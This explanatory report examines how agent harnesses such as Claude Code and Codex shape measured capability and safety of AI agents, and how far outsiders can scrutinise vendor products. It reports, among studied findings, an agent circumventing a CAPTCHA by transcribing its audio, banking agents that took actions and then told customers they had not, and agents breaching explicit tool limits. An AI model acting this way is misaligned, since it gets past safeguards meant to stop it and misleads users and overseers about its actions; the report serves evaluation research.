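# Independent scrutiny of AI agents when the vendor controls the harness

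## What is an agent harness, and what does its owner control?

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task, such as repairing software, in many steps, with a language model choosing each step. The model is a trained network that turns input text or images into output. It cannot open a file or run a command by itself. A second program, called the agent harness or scaffold, builds the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests, feeds back the results, and decides when to retry or stop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is an example. Anthropic writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

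The companies that train the leading models now also make harnesses for them. A native harness is made by the model's vendor, such as Claude Code for Claude or Codex for OpenAI's GPT models. A third-party harness is made by anyone else, such as the open-source OpenHands or OpenCode. When one company owns the model, the harness and the stored records, outsiders studying the agent's behavior depend on that company for much of the evidence.

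A harness can be very small. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents a research prototype whose central loop takes 18 lines of code. Commercial harnesses are much larger. In *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison counted 844,530 lines in Grok Build, the coding agent of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and 950,933 in Codex. For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses and sorted the contents into seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, the coordination of several agents, and the hooks through which users add their own features. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines a harness by only four elements (a loop, tools, context management and runtime control) and finds all four in both Claude Code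 and Codex.

These parts matter to anyone testing an agent because its performance depends on the harness as well as the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) represents the agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, for model and harness, and argues that success, efficiency and safety result from the interaction between them.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer types "fix this failing test" into a coding agent on her own computer. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* does the same for Claude Code.

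The harness adds a lot of text before her request when it sends it to the model. Codex includes general instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user's own files, and the name of the current folder. The instructions that a harness places ahead of the request make up the system prompt, and many users never see them. Anyone can read Codex's general instructions in its public code, and the user can replace them with her own. Codex then sends everything through the API, the interface that a customer's software uses to send requests to a vendor's model. OpenAI's server arranges the final prompt and adds a system message whose content only OpenAI controls.

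Claude Code also adds text to the conversation as the work goes on. Anthropic gives the example of a user who finds that the agent has credited itself as co-author of a code change, though she never asked for this. The instruction to do so may have come from a reminder that the harness inserted, and a setting can change or remove that instruction. A researcher who did not know about the reminder could easily attribute the behavior to the model.

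The model, running on the vendor's servers, now returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run the test suite". The user can read the full tool call, but she can't read most of the reasoning trace, the text the model writes while thinking. Codex receives a summary of the trace and an encrypted block. The program on her machine stores the block and sends it back with the next request, and OpenAI's server can decrypt it. Bolin links this design to privacy, because customers who have asked OpenAI to retain none of their data still benefit from earlier reasoning when the block is sent with the request. But he also calls the reasoning proprietary, and the encryption hides it from both customers and researchers. The user does control the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

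The harness controls whether the command runs. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the programmer approves each file edit and shell command. In Auto mode, a classifier, which is a separate automatic check, reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. The programmer chooses the mode and can approve trusted commands in advance, while Anthropic supplies the classifier. Codex confines commands from its own shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine. The sandbox does not cover tools that the user connects from outside services. Those tools need their own guards, and anyone testing the product's safety would have to know this.

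The harness then runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. Anthropic describes a typical sequence for fixing a failing test: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. Codex resends the conversation with every request and does not rely on a copy at OpenAI. This helps scrutiny because most of the trajectory, the step-by-step record of inputs, tool calls, results and outputs, passes through the user's own machine. Claude Code also saves each message, tool use and result to a plain-text file on that machine. The programmer can give this file to a researcher, and it contains nearly everything except the full reasoning and whatever the server added.

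A model can take in only so much text at once, so on long jobs the harness compacts the conversation, replacing it with something shorter. Claude Code writes a summary that keeps the user's requests and key code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If a programmer starts by telling the agent not to touch a folder and the agent edits it two hours later, it is as plausible that the summary dropped the instruction as that the model ignored it. Codex at first wrote its summaries in ordinary text. It now calls a function on OpenAI's server that returns an encrypted item in place of the old conversation. Bolin says the change was made for efficiency, and there is no reason to doubt that, but outsiders can no longer read what the agent carries forward.

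A harness may also hand part of the job to subagents, which are separate runs that each start with a fresh context. In Claude Code, the main conversation receives only a summary of a subagent's work. A run ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, when the user interrupts, or when the harness reaches a limit. Mini-SWE-agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, limits cost and the number of steps. Most score tables count a run stopped by such a limit as a failure, although the model might have finished with a few more steps.

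### Four arrangements

How much of this an outsider can inspect depends on where the harness runs and whether its code is public. Current products fall into four classes.

| Arrangement | Current examples | What an outsider can read | What an outsider can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model through the API, in the researcher's own harness | Any vendor's API model in mini-SWE-agent | The whole harness and the trajectory, without full reasoning | Everything except the model and the server's processing |
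| Native harness on the user's computer, open code | Codex CLI, Grok Build, DeepSeek Harness, Gemini CLI | The harness code and the trajectory | The code, the settings, often the model |
| Native harness on the user's computer, closed code | Claude Code, Antigravity CLI | Documentation and, for Claude Code, local session files | Settings and extensions |
| Agent that the vendor hosts | Codex web, Google's managed Antigravity Agent | What the vendor's interface returns | The task and the settings on offer |

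A researcher who writes her own harness has the most control, but not complete control. The research group Epoch AI ran several open models through different API providers and found that the same model's score varied by provider. In one case, a routing service failed to pass the reasoning-effort setting correctly to Amazon's servers, so the model performed alike at low, medium and high effort, and nothing in the researcher's own code would have revealed the fault.

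Open native harnesses became common in the summer of 2026. SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) announced the release of the agent loop, the tools and the extension system, and invited users to compile the program themselves. The release followed an outcry over the tool uploading users' folders to the company's cloud. In the released code, Willison found the main system prompt and the remains of the upload function, which now returns only a fixed error. Open code permits this kind of check, but with limits. The repository held a single commit, so it did not show earlier versions, and no code on a laptop can confirm that a company has deleted files from its servers.

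An open harness can also depend on closed services. *Codex as a platform*, by Bonamy and Choi of OpenAI (2026), presents Codex as a layer developers can inspect and adapt, while "model access and managed services remain separate". As evidence that harness design matters, it cites GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 13.3% to 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments. The gain came from retaining the model's reasoning between steps and from compaction. In the newsletter post *OpenAI Gave Away the Loop. The Meter Stayed*, rickhigh objects that both are features of OpenAI's paid API, so copying the public code doesn't reproduce the improvement. The objection seems right, and it fits Bolin's account of where the encrypted reasoning and the compaction come from. The public code shows when Codex calls for compaction, but not what the server does with the call.

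Openness does not always last, either. Google's Gemini CLI was open source, but on June 18, 2026 the company moved individual users to Antigravity CLI, which FOSS Force (2026) describes as proprietary. Enterprise customers and holders of paid API keys kept the older tool, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026). A researcher with a paid key can therefore still inspect Gemini CLI, but most individual users have had to stop using it.

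Claude Code is the main closed harness on users' machines, but outsiders have seen its source code because Anthropic accidentally leaked it in March 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 built-in tools in a snapshot that was in circulation. An accidental leak is a poor basis for regular scrutiny, and the snapshot becomes less reliable with each new release. Researchers can more dependably use Anthropic's software kit for developers, which bundles the Claude Code program and, according to Anthropic's *Agent loop*, runs the same execution loop. With it they can script hundreds of runs of the closed harness and record the results, as far as Anthropic's terms permit.

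Hosted agents leave the least to inspect, because the vendor runs both the harness and the machine on which the agent acts. The vendor also decides how long each version stays available. In September 2026, a new version of Google's managed Antigravity Agent renamed the built-in file tools and replaced rewrites of whole files with edits to a range of lines. Digital Matters' *Antigravity Agent 09-2026* (2026) gave October 5 as the shut-off date for the May version. After the shut-off, anyone who had published results on the May version could no longer repeat them.

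A brand name can cover more than one of these classes. The command-line version of Codex is open, but OpenAI's *Open source* page lists the code editor extension and the hosted web version as closed. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's secret weapon underneath Codex*, the same harness also powers ChatGPT Work, which is aimed at a much wider audience. A finding about "Codex" is therefore hard to use unless the reader knows which version it covers.

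### Three things to verify

People who ask whether an agent is capable or safe may be asking what the model can do, what the product does under test, or what the product does in ordinary use. Evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about another.

Epoch AI recommends a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding the limit of what current systems can do. These purposes conflict because a common harness treats every model alike but may leave some short of their best. Elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, usually requires fitting the harness to the model. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's result by up to 11%. A low score in a plain harness is therefore a lower bound on a model's ability and weak evidence of its upper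 limit. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that some vendors reportedly train their models for use with a particular harness, which would put those models at a disadvantage in any other.

A test of the product tests the model and harness together. Suppose a researcher finds, through the API, that a model will request the deletion of a folder it should not touch. In Claude Code, the Auto classifier might block the same request, so the finding about the model would overstate the danger of the product. The finding could just as easily understate the danger, because the product may supply tools, saved memory and subagents that the researcher's simple loop lacked, and these could allow damage that her test did not cover.

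Ordinary use differs again. A test normally starts from a clean folder with fixed settings, while users accumulate notes from past sessions, connect outside services, interrupt the agent halfway and run whichever version they last installed. Their permissions can also differ. Claude Code starts interactive terminal sessions in Auto mode by default from version 2.1.283, but earlier versions did so only on certain subscription plans, so two people with the same model and the same request could have had different safeguards. A researcher's own runs also cannot represent everyone else's. Codex has about 10 million monthly users, according to OODA Loop, and the vendor is far better placed to see patterns across them through telemetry, the usage and behaviour data that a product sends back to its maker.

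When users complain that an agent has got worse, the model may not have changed. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* points out that harness code changes much faster than vendors retrain models, and that an update can alter the available tools, how context is handled or when the agent stops. If the harness is open, a researcher can run an earlier version with the same model and see whether the fault disappears. She can't do this with a hosted agent whose old version is gone, so she can report that something changed but can't find out what.

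## How much does the harness change a model's measured ability?

Researchers measure how much of an agent's score comes from its harness by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it. In a locked-harness protocol, every model runs in the same harness, which gives a fair ranking of the models for that harness only. In a factorial protocol, several models each run in several harnesses, so researchers can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the harness and see whether particular pairs do unusually well or badly. Several groups ran factorial experiments in 2026. Changing the harness moved scores by zero to about 45 points, depending on the model and the tasks.

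### One model in several harnesses

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and task set. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, plus two native pairings (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex), on three sets of tasks. The four harnesses were OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, Pi (a minimal harness with four tools) and a coding agent the team built from the open framework openJiuwen. The tasks came from TUA-Bench (120 general jobs in a command-line terminal), ALE-CLI (99 professional workflows) and Terminal-Bench 4 (63 hard command-line problems). The team requested high reasoning effort in every run and left most other settings at each harness's defaults.

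On Terminal-Bench 4, the order of Claude and GPT depended on the harness:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude minus GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |

Each task counts for 1.6 points. Claude leads by five tasks in OpenHands (36 to 31), but Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so a repeat could erase that lead. GPT leads by 19 tasks in Pi, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the harness changes the size of the gap, but less safe to conclude that Claude is the better model in OpenHands. For four of the five models, the best harness also varied across the three sets of tasks. The exception was Kimi K3, which scored highest in openJiuwen on all three.

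The trajectories explain some of these differences. In one TUA-Bench task, Kimi had to move text in an image, and it started the image editor GIMP with a command that never finishes. Pi sets no time limit on shell commands, so the run hung until the 40-minute deadline and scored zero. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the cause, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and passed. The zero in Pi is not evidence that Kimi can't recover from such an error, because Pi never reported the problem to it. Across Terminal-Bench 4 and TUA-Bench, 34 Pi runs ended in a blocked command. GPT did well in Pi partly because it set its own time limits on more than half of its shell calls.

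Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found a gap of similar size on a different kind of work. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and ran five models in three harnesses, planning three attempts at each of 139 questions. The first harness, ReAct, is a plain loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model writes a plan and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points.

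That figure excludes runs that crashed because of a fault in how Anthropic's software reported failed web fetches. When Starace counted those runs as wrong answers, the gap fell to 14 points. Counting them this way penalises the two planning harnesses for something they did not cause, because the fault affected them much more than ReAct. But excluding the runs could make the same harnesses look better than they are, because questions on which a web fetch fails may also be harder.

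ReAct also had different tools from the planning harnesses, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The two planning harnesses shared the same tools and gave Opus similar results, so nearly all of the gap is between them and ReAct, where both the loop and the tools changed. To contain costs, Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off, contrary to the registered plan. Making the model write a plan may have replaced some of the reasoning that a user of Opus would normally switch on, in which case the gap would be smaller in ordinary use. GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points under the same conditions.

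Other experiments found small differences in pass rate and very large differences in cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks (300 trials). Each model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and with 50 tasks most of those differences could be chance. The number of tokens, the units of text by which vendors bill, differed up to 40-fold. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode about 1.15 million. Vats and Golev say some of this difference may come from how each harness counts tokens, but Li and colleagues also found large differences in cost. In their tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% in Pi at $4.66 a task and 52.4% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94. Differences in token use can also affect scores, since a tester who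 gives every harness the same token budget will cut off the one that uses more tokens sooner.

Each harness in Vats and Golev's study also failed in its own way, regardless of the model it ran. Goose tended to stop when stuck, while OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution as finished. Each counts as one failed task, but the wrong solution is worse for a user who doesn't check.

The evidence is mixed on whether better models depend less on the harness, which would make this problem fade with time. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for the small Qwen3.8-27B. Models with higher average scores generally varied less, but on 26 further tasks with images and other media, Kimi K3's score ranged from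 28.1 in Codex to 72.7 in OpenClaw. On the harder GAIA questions, the strongest Claude model varied as much as the weakest, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would vary less.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It compares the small mini-SWE-agent with the more elaborate OpenCode, using ten open models on three kinds of programming work. For fixing reported bugs, OpenCode mainly helped weaker models. On open-ended work, such as building a whole program, only the stronger models could make use of its extra features. This suggests that harness effects will persist on the difficult tasks toward which vendors are moving their products. In *ShellBench* (2026), which covers some of the newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points lower in Claude Code than it averaged across five harnesses.

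### Does the harness matter more than the model?

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that, on long tasks with leading models of comparable ability, changing the harness often moves scores as much as changing the model does, and sometimes more. If they are right, leaderboards that list only model names credit models with gains that came from harnesses. They reason that a model receives only the context the harness builds for it, and can correct a mistake only if the harness reports that something went wrong. Kimi's trouble with GIMP fits this explanation well.

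To make the claim testable, they write B(M,H) for the score of model M in harness H and split the variance of the scores into three parts:

Var(B(M,H)) = Var_M(E_H(B)) + Var_H(E_M(B)) + Var(M × H)

The model part, Var_M(E_H(B)), is the variance of the models' averages, each taken over all the harnesses. The harness part, Var_H(E_M(B)), is the variance of the harnesses' averages, each taken over all the models. The interaction, Var(M × H), is the remaining variance, and it is large when a harness helps one model and hurts another.

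For example, Claude averages 40.9 over the four harnesses in the table above, and GPT averages 54.0. Each is about 6.5 points from the overall average of 47.4, so the variance due to the model is the square of that distance, about 43. The harness averages are 53.2, 43.7, 45.2 and 47.6, and their variance is 13. If the model and harness effects simply added, Claude would score about 46.6 in OpenHands, which is the overall average minus 6.5 for the model plus 5.8 for the harness. It actually scored 57.1. Squaring the gap between the actual and predicted scores, and averaging over all eight scores, gives an interaction of 47. The model accounts for about 42% of the total variance, the harness for 13% and the interaction for 46% (the shares exceed 100% because of rounding).

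Zhang and colleagues give two criteria for testing their claim, and this example meets only the first. The first is that the harness and the interaction together should outweigh the model, which they do here by 58% to 42%. The second is that an experiment would refute the claim if scores varied more between models in the same harness than between harnesses for the same model. Here the average variance is 90 between models and 60 between harnesses. The criteria give different results because the interaction is so large. The first assigns all of it to the harness, while the second adds it to both sides, where it cancels out. Since the interaction depends on both the model and the harness, neither choice is obviously right.

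Two models could not settle the general claim anyway, because the model part then rests on a single difference. Choosing two models closer in ability would shrink it, and adding a weak model would inflate it. Applying the formula to the rest of Li and colleagues' scores in the four shared harnesses, and to an experiment that Zhang and colleagues ran themselves, shows how much this matters:

| Models and tasks | Model | Harness | Interaction |
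|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT, Terminal-Bench 4 | 42% | 13% | 46% |
| All five models, Terminal-Bench 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| All five models, TUA-Bench | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| All five models, ALE-CLI | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| Zhang and colleagues' three models, SWE-bench Verified | 3% | 88% | 9% |

The five models differ widely on Terminal-Bench 4, where DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 7% and GPT 54%, so the choice of model dominates. They are much closer on the other two benchmarks, where the three parts are about equal. Zhang and colleagues got their result with GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, which they picked because the three were nearly tied on a coding leaderboard. They ran these models in three of their own harnesses, ranging from a bare loop with no retries to one that could check its work and roll back mistakes. With similar models and deliberately dissimilar harnesses, the harness was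 almost certain to have the larger effect. They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons, but some of those gaps were half a point, which is one task in one of two runs.

Zhang and colleagues restrict the claim to comparable models, so the five-model result on Terminal-Bench 4 falls outside it. But they concede that they judge comparability by how close models are on leaderboards, and that leaderboard scores themselves depend on harnesses. Without an independent test of comparability, anyone can make the claim look true or false by choosing the models.

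Larger collections of results disagree for similar reasons. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates the effects of model and harness across many benchmarks and finds that the gap between the best and worst model is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. However, its statistical model has no interaction term, so a harness that helps one model and harms another can appear to have no effect. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports canceling effects of this kind for Kimi in Codex, which scored below its baseline on one benchmark and above it on another.

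Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection that reports accuracy and cost for agents on several benchmarks. After allowing for cost and benchmark, they find that harnesses explain more of the variation in performance than models do, and that changing the harness substantially reorders the models on most benchmarks. However, most of the harnesses in their data were specialised for one benchmark, and the researchers measured many of the effects against a single general-purpose harness. Comparing specialised harnesses with a general-purpose one will tend to show large differences.

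The three-part formula also has no term for chance, so random variation between runs inflates the other parts. In a large grid, most of it ends up in the interaction. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) notes that several recent harness comparisons ran each pair only once or twice. *MedicalHarness* (2026) adds a fourth part for the variation between repeated runs of the same pair. This is the right remedy, but it multiplies the cost of an already expensive experiment.

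Based on current evidence, the choice of harness can easily determine which of two models close in ability ranks higher, but it seldom lifts a weak model above a much stronger one. Leaderboards are least reliable at the top, where readers pay most attention to small differences.

### Do the vendors' own harnesses have an advantage?

If vendors fit their models to their own harnesses, as some reportedly do, tests in third-party harnesses could badly understate what the products can do. Zhang and colleagues cite an apparent example. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code.

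The harness may account for only part of the 9.5-point difference. The figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, and the two scores may come from different testers who allowed different numbers of steps, tokens or attempts. A vendor reporting on its own product also has an incentive to choose generous settings. Zhang and colleagues treat such public comparisons as observational, which is why they ran a controlled experiment.

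In February 2026, the research organisation METR ran a better-controlled comparison using a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) at which the model succeeds half the time. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 in a simple ReAct harness and GPT-5 in Triframe, a harness in which the model proposes several actions, rates them and carries out the best. It then measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. To gauge the role of chance, it recalculated each comparison on many random resamplings of the data, called bootstrap samples. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, about what would be expected if the two harnesses performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it may have done somewhat worse, but the difference is not statistically significant.

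METR lists several reasons for caution. Claude Code might have needed more tokens, though quadrupling its token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result. GPT-5-Codex, a version specialised for programming, might have done better in Codex than plain GPT-5. METR's adaptations of the two products were "still rough around the edges", and extra instructions not to give up early might have helped moderately. The tasks also ran without human input, while people usually watch and correct these products as they work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although no user was present to reply.

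The last reason seems the most serious because tuning would not remove it. A product made for conversation may be more useful in conversation than in an unattended test. Both models are also more than a year old. METR's result weighs against the idea that native harnesses reveal a great deal of hidden ability. It does not refute Zhang and colleagues, who compared poor harnesses with good ones, whereas METR compared the vendors' harnesses with simple ones that already worked well.

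Experiments with newer models also mostly show no consistent advantage for the vendor's own harness. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two of the three benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex trailed another harness by 2.2 to 4.8 points on every benchmark when running GPT. Yao and colleagues found that all three GPT-5.6 models scored slightly higher on general tasks in Claude Code, a competitor's product, than in Codex, although Codex was the best harness for two of them on the 26 tasks with images and other media. In *ShellBench*, GPT-6 Astra in Pi and Claude Fable 5.2 in Hermes tied for the top score of 65.3%, and both harnesses come from third parties. The main counterexample comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard,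 where agents reproduce the results of published research.

### Do safety results change as well?

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the largest study of the question, found small effects on average. Gringras put questions from four safety benchmarks to six models, both directly through the API and through three simple harnesses. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 answers collected. The share of safe answers fell by 0.8 percentage points in a ReAct harness and in one where a critic reviews each answer, well within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance as negligible. It fell by 7.3 points in a "map-reduce" harness, which splits a question into parts and gives each to a separate worker.

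Part of that larger drop seems to come from the format of the questions. Most were multiple-choice, and the workers in the map-reduce harness usually received their parts without the answer options. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching the same items between multiple-choice and open answers moved scores on most benchmarks by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. Scores barely changed when the format stayed the same and a different harness showed every worker the whole question. Of 1,100 open answers, 843 passed without that harness and 837 passed with it.

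The averages hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. Gringras's study also mostly tests answers rather than actions. Even in the ReAct harness, the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs, and the tools were a calculator, a text search and a notepad. The study is therefore good evidence that a simple loop around a question has little effect on the average safety of the answer, but much weaker evidence about agents that can delete files or move money.

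*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four open models of moderate size in a simulated retail bank, under rules adapted from EU consumer and financial law. Each model ran in five harnesses on 156 cases, for a total of 3,120 episodes, which were scored on the agent's actions and the messages it sent. Averaged over the models, the harnesses differed little, with 87.3% to 92.1% of cases handled correctly. For individual models, the spread across harnesses ranged from 1.9 to 11.5 percentage points. The model with the widest spread, qwen3.8-flash-next, ranked first of the four when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions, and last when it had to look up the bank's rules through a search tool. The test for an interaction between model and harness fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07), so it is plausible but not established here that harness effects differ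 between models.

Some failures persisted under every harness. The models often miscounted days when a rule set a deadline, and the reviewing copy did not improve results on the 14-day withdrawal rule, plausibly because it made the same error. In 26% of the violations, the agent took an action and then told the customer it had not, so anyone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

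Studies of agents with more powerful tools report larger effects. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), changing the harness changed the success rate of attacks on the same model by more than a factor of four, and also changed which model looked safest. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, found that the choice of harness affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. Li and colleagues describe a case that shows how this can happen. During a shopping task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out, and in three harnesses it stopped and asked the user to solve it. Two of the harnesses ended the run there, and the model scored zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically sent a standard message to continue with the task. After the second such message, the model installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test and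 got through. The benchmark gave it full marks, so someone who saw only the scores would have mistaken the circumvention for greater ability.

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of vendors' products with a shared harness. The researchers gave agents ordinary tasks with explicit limits on which tools and records they could use, and recorded every breach through channels the agents could not see. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.34 for respecting the limits in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and 0.43 in Claude Code. ChatGPT-5.4's score fell from 0.53 in OpenClaw to 0.34 in Codex. Each model completed more of its tasks in its vendor's harness. Liu and colleagues attribute ChatGPT-5.4's lower safety score in Codex to the larger number of actions it took there, since each action could breach a limit.

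### From an outsider's score to the product

A score earned without cheating is a lower bound on a model's ability, which can be much higher. Starace cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62% with more.

The bound applies to the best the model could do in any harness. It does not apply to the product, because the vendor's harness may not be the best one. Li and colleagues' data make it possible to check how well other harnesses stand in for two real products:

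| Product | Tasks | Score in the native harness | Scores in the four other harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | TUA-Bench | 68.9 | 58.2 to 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | ALE-CLI | 54.3 | 43.5 to 53.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2 | 30.2 to 57.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | TUA-Bench | 63.7 | 61.0 to 66.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | ALE-CLI | 56.3 | 49.0 to 58.5 |
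| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Terminal-Bench 4 | 55.6 | 49.2 to 60.3 |

The substitute harness scored lower than the vendor's product in 17 of the 24 comparisons and higher in the other seven. Ten of the twelve substitute scores for Codex were within 5 points of the product's score, compared with only five of twelve for Claude Code, where the score from Pi on Terminal-Bench 4 was off by 19 points. Some of the difference is due to chance, because each task was run only once. Still, an outsider who used Claude's score in Pi to estimate Claude Code's ability would have been badly wrong, and one who used its score in OpenHands would have been wrong in the opposite direction.

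A high score in a third-party harness is good evidence that the model has the ability and that someone with API access could use it, whatever the product does. For questions about misuse, that may be all that matters. A low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, and the researcher should read the trajectories before drawing any conclusion from it. If the failures are hung commands, rejected tool calls or exhausted budgets, the product may well do better. If the model had clear feedback and still chose the wrong approach, as Huyut's agents did with dates, a different harness is less likely to help.

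Safety findings from one harness set neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often an agent will break its limits in another. By Liu and colleagues' figures, a tester who relied on OpenClaw would have overstated how often Claude Code breaks its limits and understated how often Codex does.

Starace recommends running at least one alternative harness, which takes little effort compared with the harm of a wrong conclusion. A result that holds in several dissimilar harnesses is more likely to hold in the vendor's, but only a test of the product can confirm it. Even then, the test applies only to the version tested. Li and colleagues, for example, used Claude Code 2.1.251, which predates the wider switch to Auto mode.

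## Can outsiders test the product that people use?

Anyone with a subscription can run Claude Code or Codex on a set of tasks and count the successes, but it is hard for them to know exactly what they tested. A vendor can change the product's settings, its instructions and even the model behind it from one day to the next, without changing the API that many independent testers use. Detecting a small change takes more runs than most outsiders can afford, and they can seldom find its cause without the vendor's help.

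### What an API test leaves out

A tester who uses the API chooses the instructions and settings sent with each request, but in a product the vendor chooses most of them. Reasoning effort is the simplest example. Claude Code sends the API an effort value, which is Anthropic's default unless the user changes it, and most users don't. When Anthropic lowered the default in March 2026, most users stayed on the new setting even after Anthropic added notices explaining how to raise it. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Pro subscribers could not change the default in Claude's desktop app or in Cowork, another Anthropic product. A tester who ran the same model at high effort through the API would not have tested what those customers received.

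Safety filters can also make the apps and the API behave differently. When a filter flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's apps pass it to a weaker model, while the API returns a refusal unless the customer has asked for a substitute. The harness may also use a second model for reasons unrelated to safety. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Reddit users found that Claude Code handed subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. Only the detailed logs showed this. An Opus score measured in Claude Code may therefore partly reflect Haiku's work.

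Vendors often introduce changes in stages, so the product can differ between two sessions on the same day. One developer's saved files from March 2026 show Anthropic gradually hiding the model's reasoning. The reasoning was missing from 1.5% of reasoning blocks on March 5, from 58% on March 8 and from all of them by March 12. Someone testing the product that week would have tested a mixture of two configurations.

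Sometimes outsiders can't use the API either. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 for selected partners only. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, notes that independent testers could evaluate only Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards.

### The Claude Code faults of March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, many developers complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published in late April, traced the complaints to three separate changes in the harness. The changes affected Claude Code, Cowork and the software kit developers use to script Claude Code, but not the API.

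| Change | Introduced | Repaired | Models affected | Tests that would have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort cut from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Any in which the tester set the effort |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Any that used only fresh sessions |
| Instruction to write briefly | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Any with the tester's own system prompt |

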